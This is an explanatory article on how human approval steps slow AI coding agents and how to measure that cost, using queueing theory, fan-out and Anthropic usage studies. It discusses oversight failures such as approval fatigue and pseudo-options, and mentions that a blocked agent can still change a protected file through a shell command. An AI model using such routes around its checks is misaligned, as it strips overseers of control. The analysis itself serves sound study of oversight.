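# The speed cost of human-in-the-loop oversight: how to measure it and how to reduce it

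## What is a human approval step, and why does it cost time?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and can usually influence what it does. A common form is the approval step, where an automated system stops until a person allows or refuses its next action. Companies put approval steps into software that writes code or makes payments, and armed forces put them into weapons. An approval step can prevent a harmful action, but it also has a speed cost, which is the extra elapsed time or lost output compared with doing the same work without oversight.

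Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, then goes into a meeting at ten o'clock. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps without further instruction. The developer's employer has an Enterprise plan, so sessions start in Manual mode unless someone changes the setting. In that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It can read files without asking, and does so until 10:05, when it needs to run a command that rebuilds the test database. It stops and displays a prompt, but the developer is in the meeting and doesn't see it.

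The developer then has to notice the prompt. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains how to set up a desktop notification, which goes out once the prompt has waited about six seconds. *How to get notified when Claude Code needs your input*, by the software firm makandra, describes the firm's own set-up, which came out of frustration at returning to an agent that had needed an answer ten seconds into the task. But a notification is little help while the developer is presenting to a client. When the meeting ends at 10:45, the developer stops thinking about the client, opens the terminal and reads the command, and probably some of the agent's earlier steps too, because the command alone does not show what it is for. The developer can refuse the command, allow it once, or allow it and ask not to see it again. For a shell command, Anthropic makes that last choice permanent within the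 project. At 10:46 the developer allows the command, and the agent resumes.

The agent worked for five of the 46 minutes. Another 40 were response wait, the time between a request for approval and when a person starts to look at it. The remaining minute was review time, when the person examines the request. These two delays need different remedies. A clearer prompt would not have brought the developer out of the meeting sooner, and a louder notification does not help with a command that takes ten minutes to understand.

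The developer also loses time that the agent's log doesn't show. Someone who answers a request has to stop other work, work out what the agent is doing, and then get back into the original task. On the second of these steps, Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that industrial plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately does so with very little information. Those times shouldn't be applied to code review, but a one-minute review probably takes more than a minute of the developer's time.

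There is also a trade-off between response wait and interruption. If the developer had skipped the meeting and watched the terminal, the response wait would have shrunk to seconds and the agent would have finished sooner. But the developer would have spent the morning monitoring the agent, which defeats much of the purpose of handing over the task.

### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, to autonomous weapons and to machine learning, where it can simply mean that people label data or rate outputs. The weapons debate supplies the most useful definitions for oversight. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.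 With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also apply to consequential actions outside weapons, and they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop waits for consent, so the person's absence delays the action, whereas a system with a person on the loop acts unless stopped, so the person's absence makes it less safe. Where approval is required, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

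Organizations draw the boundaries of the middle category differently. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. The US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes weapons that a human supervises, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the department's policy. People who agree that a weapon is "autonomous" may therefore still disagree about whether anyone can stop it.

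A single agent usually mixes the categories. In Manual mode, the developer is out of the loop when the agent reads a file and in the loop when it tries to run a command. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot resolve something alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. In their running example, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role and keep the model, its tools and its surroundings fixed. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or remove those requests without making the agent any more capable.

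### Meaningful control

A person in the loop has meaningful control over an action only if they have the information and time to judge it, the competence to understand what is on the screen, and the power to change the outcome.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for whether oversight reduces risk. They require causal power (the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation), self-control (the person can stay attentive, decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (the person wants to reduce the risk). They leave competence off the list because they think it makes the other conditions more likely. Time pressure makes them less likely. A reviewer with a few seconds may not learn enough to judge, and one with a split second to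 override may not manage to press the button.

The developer back from the meeting could fail on any of these. The prompt shows the command, but perhaps not its side effects. IMDA warns that people who "vibe code", letting an agent write their software from plain-language requests, may lack the engineering knowledge to review what it produces. The developer may also lack power, even with a working "no" button. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". Refusing a coding agent's edit can be a subtler example. Anthropic tells its users that an agent whose editing tools are kept away from a protected file can still change that file with a shell command. Refusing an edit therefore prevents it only if the other routes to the same edit need approval as well. The developer also wants the bug fixed, which can make it harder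 to look for reasons to say no.

A click shows that somebody consented, but any of these failures can still lie behind it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a recruiting manager who sees each job candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. Although the manager was trained to review all the scores, they study the green candidates and only glance at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person made each one by hand. Its test is whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

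That test comes from data protection law and covers significant decisions about people, so it does not apply to a command that rebuilds a test database. Its reasoning is still useful here, because it shows that a person can exercise control over one approval and not over the next in the queue. The same manager, using the same screen, exercised control over the green candidates but not the red ones.

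This makes the delay hard to reduce without weakening the review, because the fastest way to shorten review time is to stop reading. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests repeat, makes this more likely. IMDA lists short response times as a possible sign of review fatigue, but a team that tracks only waiting time would record them as an improvement.

### Why faster systems make the pause more expensive

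An approval step slows the agent even when the developer is at the desk instead of in a meeting and answers every request at once. If each review takes one minute, an agent that works for five minutes between requests has a six-minute cycle and spends one of those minutes waiting. If a new model does the same work in thirty seconds and the developer still needs a minute for each review, the cycle takes a minute and a half, and the agent spends two-thirds of it waiting. The agent works ten times as fast but finishes only four times as much. Even an agent that needed no time at all could finish only six times as much as the first one, because each review would still take a minute.

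Review now takes the largest share of the time in this example, although the review itself has not got worse, and that creates pressure to remove it. Anthropic's Claude Code shows where this pressure leads. Earlier versions started in Manual mode, but sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, in which a second model (an automated reviewer) reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic recommends auto mode for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue". Where auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to that mode. The regulator IMDA asks for human approval at significant checkpoints but concedes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Human Rights Watch lists quicker response among the reasons militaries value autonomous weapons.

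Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and cockpits long before language models existed. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the rest and take over when something went wrong. A plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the job properly. A computer following fully specified rules decides faster than a person and uses more factors, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a person must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, "even when this may not be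 the most efficient method technically".

An approval step is one way of following that rule. Bainbridge's plants kept running while the operator tried to catch up, whereas the coding agent stops, and its command is no more dangerous at 10:45 than it was at 10:05. The argument also applies less strongly to a single command, which a competent developer can often tell is wrong by reading it, than to a controller making many decisions a minute. But stopping does not give the developer the context. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the old irony worse, because they produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them and because heavy use weakens the skills that reviewing needs. Theirs is a position paper, and part of its evidence is developers' own accounts of their work. They consider the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer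 that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people cannot learn to authorise well.

Bainbridge's advice depended on how long a process can safely go without intervention. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. If the process fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

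Designers who do not want a person to approve every action have four main alternatives, which they can combine. Tiered autonomy sorts actions by risk, so that some run freely, some go through an automatic check, and some need a person's approval. Claude Code does this on a small scale when it reads files without asking. In asynchronous review, a person reviews the work while the system keeps going or after it has finished. In sampled auditing, a person reviews a chosen fraction of the actions afterward. A tripwire is a preset condition that automatically pauses or stops the system. Asynchronous review and sampled auditing give up more control, because the person may see an action only after it has happened, and can then change the outcome only if the action can still be undone.

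## How can the speed cost be measured?

In the opening example, the agent was idle for 41 minutes. A log records how long the delay lasted, but not how much it mattered. The delay hardly mattered if nobody wanted the bug fix before the afternoon, but if three colleagues were waiting to release the software, each of them lost 41 minutes. Every measure of speed cost therefore needs some estimate of how the same work would have gone without oversight.

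### Four measures and what to compare them with

The most direct measure is the elapsed time that approvals add to a task. A team can estimate this by taking a batch of similar tasks and randomly choosing which ones run with approvals. Having the same developer do one task both ways would not work, because they would know the answer the second time. Tasks without approvals should run on a copy of the system, where a harmful action does no damage.

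Subtracting the recorded waits from the log takes less work but can be inaccurate. It overstates the speed cost if the person refused an action that would have led to an hour of repairs, and understates it if answering the prompt delayed the developer's own work.

Blocked time is the share of elapsed time in which a system can do nothing because it is waiting for a person. It can be measured from a log alone. In the opening example it was 41 minutes out of 46, or 89%. The difficulty is that an agent can be idle without being blocked, such as when people read its output, think about it, write new instructions or go home. If an agent finishes its task at five in the afternoon and gets a new one at nine the next morning, it has been idle for 16 hours, and approval steps caused none of that time.

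Agents' idle time may also not matter much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's staff, reports that agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. Unlike an idle person, who still draws a salary, an idle agent may cost very little unless someone needs its output.

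A usable log records whether the agent stopped for approval, to ask a question, or because it had finished. For each approval, it should also record when the agent sent the request, when a person opened it and when they decided, so that the team can separate the wait for a response from the time spent reviewing. A night spent waiting for approval counts as delay only if the agent would otherwise have worked through the night.

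Counting requests is even easier but less informative. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and can search for missing information, continue with other work, or ask the person. In that model, how often agents ask is a poor measure of how well they use that attention. If agents can withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves, the best policy has them ask more often, and the total cost falls. The model covers requests for information, not permission, but the same caution applies to a dashboard that reports "prompts per day".

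Lost output is the work a team fails to finish because of oversight. Measuring it requires a unit of work that stays the same with and without approvals, which is hard to find. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows what can be estimated from logs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff actually spent.

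METR measured the time people spent by counting ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window once even if the person had several sessions open, which avoids counting the same ten minutes for every agent. This method is too coarse for approvals, because a single typed sentence counts as ten minutes and someone who only presses "allow" may not be counted.

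METR found that people finished these tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of only 34 cases, the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small speed-up from a tenfold one, but not to detect an approval step that reduces output by a sixth. To detect an effect that small, a team should compare how much of the same kind of work it finishes in weeks with and without the approval step.

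The last measure is the human review time spent per harmful action caught. It equals the review time per request divided by the share of actions that are harmful, then by the catch rate. For the example team, a review takes one minute and one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful action spends 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, per catch, while one who catches half spends 2,000 minutes.

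A reviewer's refusal of a harmful action should count as a catch only if the system would not have blocked the action anyway. The catch rate, or the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad actions into the request stream and recording how many the reviewers catch. It lists this detection rate alongside queue age, approvals per hour and time per request.

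### The ceiling on speed-up

Suppose a task takes T hours, and people account for a share h of that time. The agent's part takes (1 − h)T. If the agent becomes s times faster and the human part stays the same, the task takes hT + (1 − h)T/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If approvals take one hour of a ten-hour task, h is 0.1. An AI ten times faster cuts the other nine hours to 54 minutes, but the approvals still take an hour. The whole task takes 1.9 hours, so it finishes only 5.3 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up stays below ten times because the approvals alone take an hour.

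The team can also use the formula to choose its next improvement. Cutting approval time from an hour to half an hour would raise the speed-up from 5.3 to 7.1, slightly more than the 6.9 it would reach if the AI worked twice as fast.

In the formula, h is the human share of the time before the speed-up. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours, at four times the normal speed, and spends another four hours in meetings. Without the agent, the coding would have taken sixteen hours and the whole day's work twenty, so h is 4/20, or 0.2, and the formula gives a speed-up of 2.5, which is METR's figure. It is easy to use the meetings' share of the sped-up day instead, which is 0.5 and would give a speed-up of only 1.6. A team that takes h from its current logs, after agents have already made it faster, will underestimate the ceiling.

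The formula assumes that the hour of human time stays fixed, but a faster agent may produce longer changes that take longer to read before approval. It also assumes that the agent and the person take turns, so it does not apply if the agent can do useful work while it waits for approval.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

The ceiling applies to a single task. A reviewer who has nothing to do while one agent works can look after another, and robotics researchers worked out how far this goes well before there were coding agents. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one user can operate effectively at once. They began with neglect time, which is how long a robot stays useful after the user stops paying attention. They combined it with interaction effort, roughly the time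 the user needs to get the robot going again:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

For agents with approval steps, fan-out is working time divided by review time, plus one. The example team's agents work for five minutes and need one minute of review, so fan-out is six. While one agent is under review, the other five are working. Olsen and Goodrich call the inverse, one sixth, robot attention demand, which is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up.

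Without approvals, the example team's ten agents take 960 actions in an eight-hour day, which is the baseline. If each agent has its own reviewer who answers at once, the six-minute cycle reduces the total to 800 actions, a loss of 17%. One reviewer can keep six agents busy, at 480 actions a day. If the same reviewer takes on all ten agents, the total is still 480, because the reviewer has only 480 minutes and each review takes one. The four extra agents add nothing, and the team produces half its baseline output.

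*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a formula without the "plus one", dividing activity time, during which the robot makes progress, by interaction time. This gives five for the example team, because an agent under review makes no progress. Both results describe the same arrangement, with six agents under supervision and five of them working at any moment.

Olsen and Wood also worked out how to measure fan-out. They first tried to find neglect time by timing how long a robot ran before it got stuck. These times were consistently too long because, as videotapes showed, users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. They settled on giving a user more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many were active on average.

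A software team can do the same from its logs, and the estimate will include time that the logs do not record. Suppose one overloaded reviewer has ten agents that each work for five minutes between requests, and on average four of them are working. Each request then takes 5/4 minutes of the reviewer's time. The log may show one-minute reviews, with the other 15 seconds spent choosing the next request and remembering what that agent was doing. Olsen and Wood count both as parts of interaction time, along with solving the problem and giving the command. They expected interaction time to grow as a user takes on more robots, since there is more to monitor and remember.

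In practice, fan-out is therefore usually lower than the formula gives. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person can handle. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can actually work alone from how long the user thinks it can. The wider that gap, the further fan-out falls below its upper limit. An approval step removes part of this problem because the agent stops by itself and the user does not have to guess when. The problem returns if a nervous user keeps checking on the agent between requests.

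Anthropic can measure working time in Claude Code directly, from when Claude starts working to when it stops. That time belongs in the fan-out formula only if Claude stopped for approval. By the same formula, someone who supervises six agents has no time left for other work. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated software teams in which each supervised agent uses some of the developers' monitoring capacity, and developers write code and fix bugs in the remaining time. Monitoring capacity limits how many supervised agents a team can have, and more capable agents need less of it.

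### Why waits grow faster than the workload

Fan-out assumes that each request arrives just as the reviewer finishes the last, but real requests bunch up. A reviewer who averages one minute per request can handle 60 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the mean wait before a review starts is one minute at 30 requests an hour, four minutes at 48, and 19 minutes at 57, so not quite doubling the number of requests makes the wait 19 times as long.

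The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, explains these numbers:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

The first factor measures congestion. It depends on utilisation (ρ), the share of the reviewer's capacity that requests take up. At 57 requests an hour, ρ is 0.95 and the factor is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A busy reviewer has little spare time to work off a backlog, so the mean wait grows without limit as ρ approaches one.

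The second factor measures how much review times vary. Here c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if every review takes exactly a minute, and one for the random variation assumed in the figures above. With identical one-minute reviews, the wait at 48 requests an hour would be two minutes instead of four. If nine reviews in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes, the average is still one minute, but the wait rises to six and a half minutes because requests queue behind the long review. The third factor, the mean review time, converts the result into minutes.

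The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. For requests that come in bursts, *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) points to an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman. It replaces the 1 in the second factor with a measure of how irregular the gaps between requests are, so clustered requests wait longer at the same utilisation. If all ten agents start work at 9:00 and ask for approval at 9:05, the last one waits nine minutes, even though the reviewer was idle until 9:05.

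Adding a second reviewer does much more than halve the wait. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, gives the formula for several reviewers who share one queue. The mean wait is the probability that all of them are busy, divided by their spare capacity. At 57 requests an hour, a second reviewer cuts the wait from 19 minutes to about 17 seconds, but each reviewer then has nothing to review for more than half the day.

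These figures assume that requests keep coming however long the queue is, which is true of customer complaints but not of agents that stop while they wait. If the agents in the example team kept working, they would send 120 requests an hour to a reviewer who can handle 60, and 480 requests would still be waiting at the end of the day. If each agent stops until its request is reviewed, there are never more than ten requests outstanding, and the delay shows up as idle agents. A manager who watches only the queue would see about four requests waiting and a fully occupied reviewer, and might think things were going well even though the team was producing half as much as it would without the waits.

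The table gives the example team's output with perfectly even timing and with random timing. The figures for random timing come from a standard model in which working times and review times both vary as assumed above. The last column shows the number of paid reviewer hours per harmful action stopped, assuming reviewers miss none.

| Reviewers for ten agents | Actions a day, even timing | Actions a day, random timing | Lost output | Paid reviewer hours per harmful action stopped (random timing) |
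|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval steps | 960 | 960 | none | none stopped |
| Ten | 800 | 800 | 17% | 100 |
| Two | 800 | 729 | 17–24% | 22 |
| One | 480 | 471 | 50–51% | 17 |

Ten reviewers give the smallest loss of output but by far the largest wage bill, since most of them spend the day waiting for requests. Two reviewers recover most of the lost output for a fraction of that wage bill. Random timing reduces output most when the reviewer has just enough capacity. One reviewer with six agents would manage 480 actions with even timing, but only about 388 with random timing, because sometimes several requests arrive at once and sometimes none do.

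### When the wait is too long

Whether four minutes is a long wait depends on the action. Under Besanson's proposed test, the mean wait for a person's answer must be shorter than the action's reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone at little cost. If the wait is longer, the answer comes too late to matter. In the worked example, a company sends every purchase order of €50,000 or more to a human operator, and the system refuses the order if no answer arrives within 600 seconds.

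The mean wait is a weak basis for this test. With one reviewer and 48 requests an hour, the mean wait is four minutes, but about 11% of requests wait longer than the ten-minute window before anyone looks at them. At 57 requests an hour, 58% do. A team would do better to set a limit on the share of requests that miss the window, and to count the review time as well as the wait.

The test also fits actions already taken better than actions on hold. If an agent has already sent a payment, the window has started, and a reviewer who responds too late can't recover the money. In Besanson's example the order is on hold, so there is nothing to undo yet, and the 600 seconds are how long the company has decided it is prepared to wait. For held actions, it is more useful to find out when the delay itself starts to do damage, for example because a supplier's offer expires.

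Besanson argues more generally that a company cannot decide which actions need approval separately from how many reviewers it employs. Each extra category of action adds requests, and the queueing formula implies that when reviewers are almost fully busy, a few more requests add a lot of waiting. Besanson ran the design only on a simulated procurement task and has no data from human operators.

### Models in which the queue changes the review

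So far the reviewer has worked at the same pace however long the queue was. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, the length of the queue affects the reviewing, and poor reviewing then lengthens the queue. An AI drafts work and a person checks it, but the person misses some mistakes, which the same team has to repair later. The AI lowers the average time a task takes but adds a few very long tasks. Because of the second factor in the waiting formula, these long tasks can add more waiting time than the lower average saves.

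In their main example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back for repairs, which raises the average to 0.85 hours. When one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes if the team works by hand and 42 minutes if it uses the AI. The AI gives the shorter wait only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour. The manual team is then so close to its limit that the AI's lower average time reduces waiting more than its greater variation increases it.

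The same thing can happen to the example team if its reviewer hurries. Suppose the reviewer gets 48 requests an hour, spends exactly one minute on each, and catches every harmful action. The mean wait is two minutes. The reviewer then cuts each review to 30 seconds but misses the harmful actions, which make up one in 1,000 requests, and spends two hours cleaning up after each miss. The average time per request, including clean-up, falls from 60 seconds to 37, but the mean wait rises to about 12 minutes. Most days would look like a success, with waits of around ten seconds, until a missed action takes two hours to clean up and more than 90 requests pile up. If a different team does the clean-up, the reviewer's figures leave out that time, a problem Bartolucci and Vivo warn about.

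Their other result is that reviewers should be more selective about what they check when the queue is longer. A minute spent on one request delays everything behind it, so the longer the queue, the more total delay it causes. To keep the combined loss from delay and missed errors low, a reviewer should check only requests whose risk of error is above a threshold. That threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from a missed error, so it rises as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common. The reviewer would then stop checking drafts with a 25% chance of containing an error, even though more drafts are bad.

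A reviewer who does this is making a sensible decision under pressure, unlike one with approval fatigue, who is tired or inattentive. A manager who responds with training or reminders to concentrate would be treating the wrong problem. Bartolucci and Vivo derived both results mathematically and illustrated them with numbers they chose themselves. They did not observe any reviewers, so their work doesn't show whether people behave this way.

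Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the software that decides which tasks to send to a person. In their model, an AI gives each task a risk score, and the system either accepts the AI's decision or passes the task to a pool of human experts. The best rule is to pass a task on when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of making the queue one task longer. The queue cost rises as the backlog grows, so the system should then send fewer tasks to people. It should send more when the AI becomes less reliable, although they prove this only for cases where the extra errors cost more than the extra congestion.

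They also prove a limit on what any such rule can do. Some tasks are too risky for the AI to decide alone. If those tasks arrive faster than the experts can handle them, every policy must either let unsafe decisions through or let the queue grow forever.

Their simulation of a content moderation team is less convincing than the proofs. Total cost is 55% lower than with a fixed threshold, but the five experts' queue under that threshold averaged less than a quarter of a task, which suggests that they were hardly used. A better-chosen fixed threshold might have narrowed the gap. The paper also gives the experts' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five people at 1.2 a minute can handle only six. Ten tasks arrive each minute, so on either figure the team would be overloaded if it reviewed everything. The simulated experts never make mistakes, however long the queue, an assumption that Bartolucci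 and Vivo give reasons to doubt.

If all 120 of the example team's requests an hour need a person and there is one reviewer, reviewing them in a better order or setting a better threshold won't help. The team has to hire a second reviewer, accept agents being idle half the time, or let some actions go ahead without a person.

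## How much do approval steps slow AI agents in practice?

Agents spend a lot of time waiting for people, but it is harder to tell how much of that time is due to approval steps, because the best-known figure combines every kind of wait.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

A study of Anthropic's staff that Wilmers and colleagues published in October 2026 found that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. An employee starts and directs these sessions, rather than leaving the agent to run by itself. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from one employee's description of the job.

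With unusually good access, the researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. But *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, points out that outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the researchers published only totals and charts. Anthropic also tripled in size during the year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of growth.

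By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) calculated these ratios by counting agents' running time, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assuming that every employee works 40 hours a week. If employees work 60 hours, the ratio falls from six to four. The running time may also include shorter waits, and removing them would lower the ratio further.

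The agents produce far more text than anyone could read. The study converted their output into reading time, assuming 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces). Hochstein lists the results for four groups of departments:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
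| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer's agents therefore produce about 6.4 million words a week. Much of that is probably code, or drafts that later drafts replace, and an engineer has no reason to read all of it. But few people can check code at 250 words a minute. Engineers at Anthropic cannot oversee their agents by reading everything, so they have to choose what to look at.

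Choosing also takes work, which the study counts as "meta-work" along with writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Some employees have set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. A language model produced these figures by classifying a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. They are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working day employees spend managing agents.

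Employees also became harder to reach. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. When people do check on their agents, they can't easily tell which request matters most. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a cut finger.

Despite all this waiting, engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, controlling for stable differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters' code output rose sharply after adoption. The researchers caution that adoption wasn't random and that more code isn't necessarily better code, although agent-written code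 was no more likely than hand-written code to be deleted or reversed.

### What would removing the waits achieve?

If agents work for 20% of the time, removing every wait would make sessions at most five times faster. Anthropic would reach that speed-up only if the agents always had something useful to do next.

Agents may also spend much of their time waiting simply because people have opened more sessions than they need. In the example team, one reviewer can keep six agents busy, and together those agents complete 480 actions a day. If the team gives that reviewer 25 agents, the share of time each agent spends waiting rises from 17% to 80%, but the team still completes 480 actions a day.

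Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. If agents ran for six hours per hour of employee work, and that was a fifth of the session time, each employee had about 30 hours of open sessions per hour of work. The figure is this high partly because the study adds up the hours of subagents, which are helper agents that can work at the same time within one session. Employees probably also leave sessions open while they do other things.

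Much of the waiting is for direction rather than approval. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, describes agents waiting for people to give instructions, confirm results or provide the next direction. Only the confirmations resemble approval steps. Separate Anthropic research on how people use Claude Code found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. An agent that finishes one feature has to wait for someone to decide on the next, and an automated reviewer can't make that decision. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They would presumably stay involved in the rest even if nothing forced them to.

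### Why agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a better idea of what agents wait for. Published in February, it covers customers as well as staff. The researchers had a language model examine 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the agent's work from the moment it starts until it stops. When the agent stopped of its own accord, these were the most common reasons:

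| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The shares allow a rough estimate of how much time approvals take. If 11% of the waiting in the workforce study were for approval, approvals would take up about 9% of session time, and removing them would make sessions about 10% faster. If people took twice as long to answer an approval request as any other, the gain would be about 19%. Both estimates are far below the fivefold ceiling. They combine data on customers from one study with data on staff from another, and they use the number of stops to estimate time spent waiting.

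A bigger problem is that the 11% probably leaves out permission prompts, like the one the developer in the opening example missed. According to Anthropic, a turn ends when the agent finishes the task, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user, whereas a permission prompt holds up an action in the middle of a turn. Anthropic also describes the agent's own decisions to stop as a complement to "permission systems", which suggests that it treats the two as different. If so, the 11% covers cases where the model chose to ask, for example before deleting a folder, but not cases where the software made it ask.

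In that case the slowdown from approvals could be well above 10%. A customer whose agent triggers twenty permission prompts in a session may lose much more time to those than to the agent's one question about which design to use. But the same study shows that many people had already avoided this delay entirely by turning the prompts off. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

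### How long agents work between stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. If the agent's turns take up a fifth of the total session time, as in the workforce study, the user takes three minutes to reply to a 45-second turn. That isn't long to read the agent's answer, perhaps try out the result, and decide what to ask for next. An agent can therefore be idle for 80% of a session even when the user is at the desk throughout.

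A few turns last much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that existing models could work independently for longer than people let them. The figure has since fallen somewhat, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a rush of new users and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

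That conclusion depends on whether turn length includes time spent waiting for approval. If it does, some of the longest turns may include a lot of waiting. The turn in the opening example would then count as at least 46 minutes long, among the longest 0.1% of turns, although the agent was idle for nearly all of it. Automatic approval, which experienced users favour, would be a simpler explanation for many long turns. Still, anyone who uses turn length to measure independence should first subtract the time spent waiting for approval.

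Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, from an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits the later finding that agents spend 80% of their time waiting. If an agent needs 39% fewer interventions but works twice as fast between them, total waiting time falls, but waiting takes up a larger share of the session.

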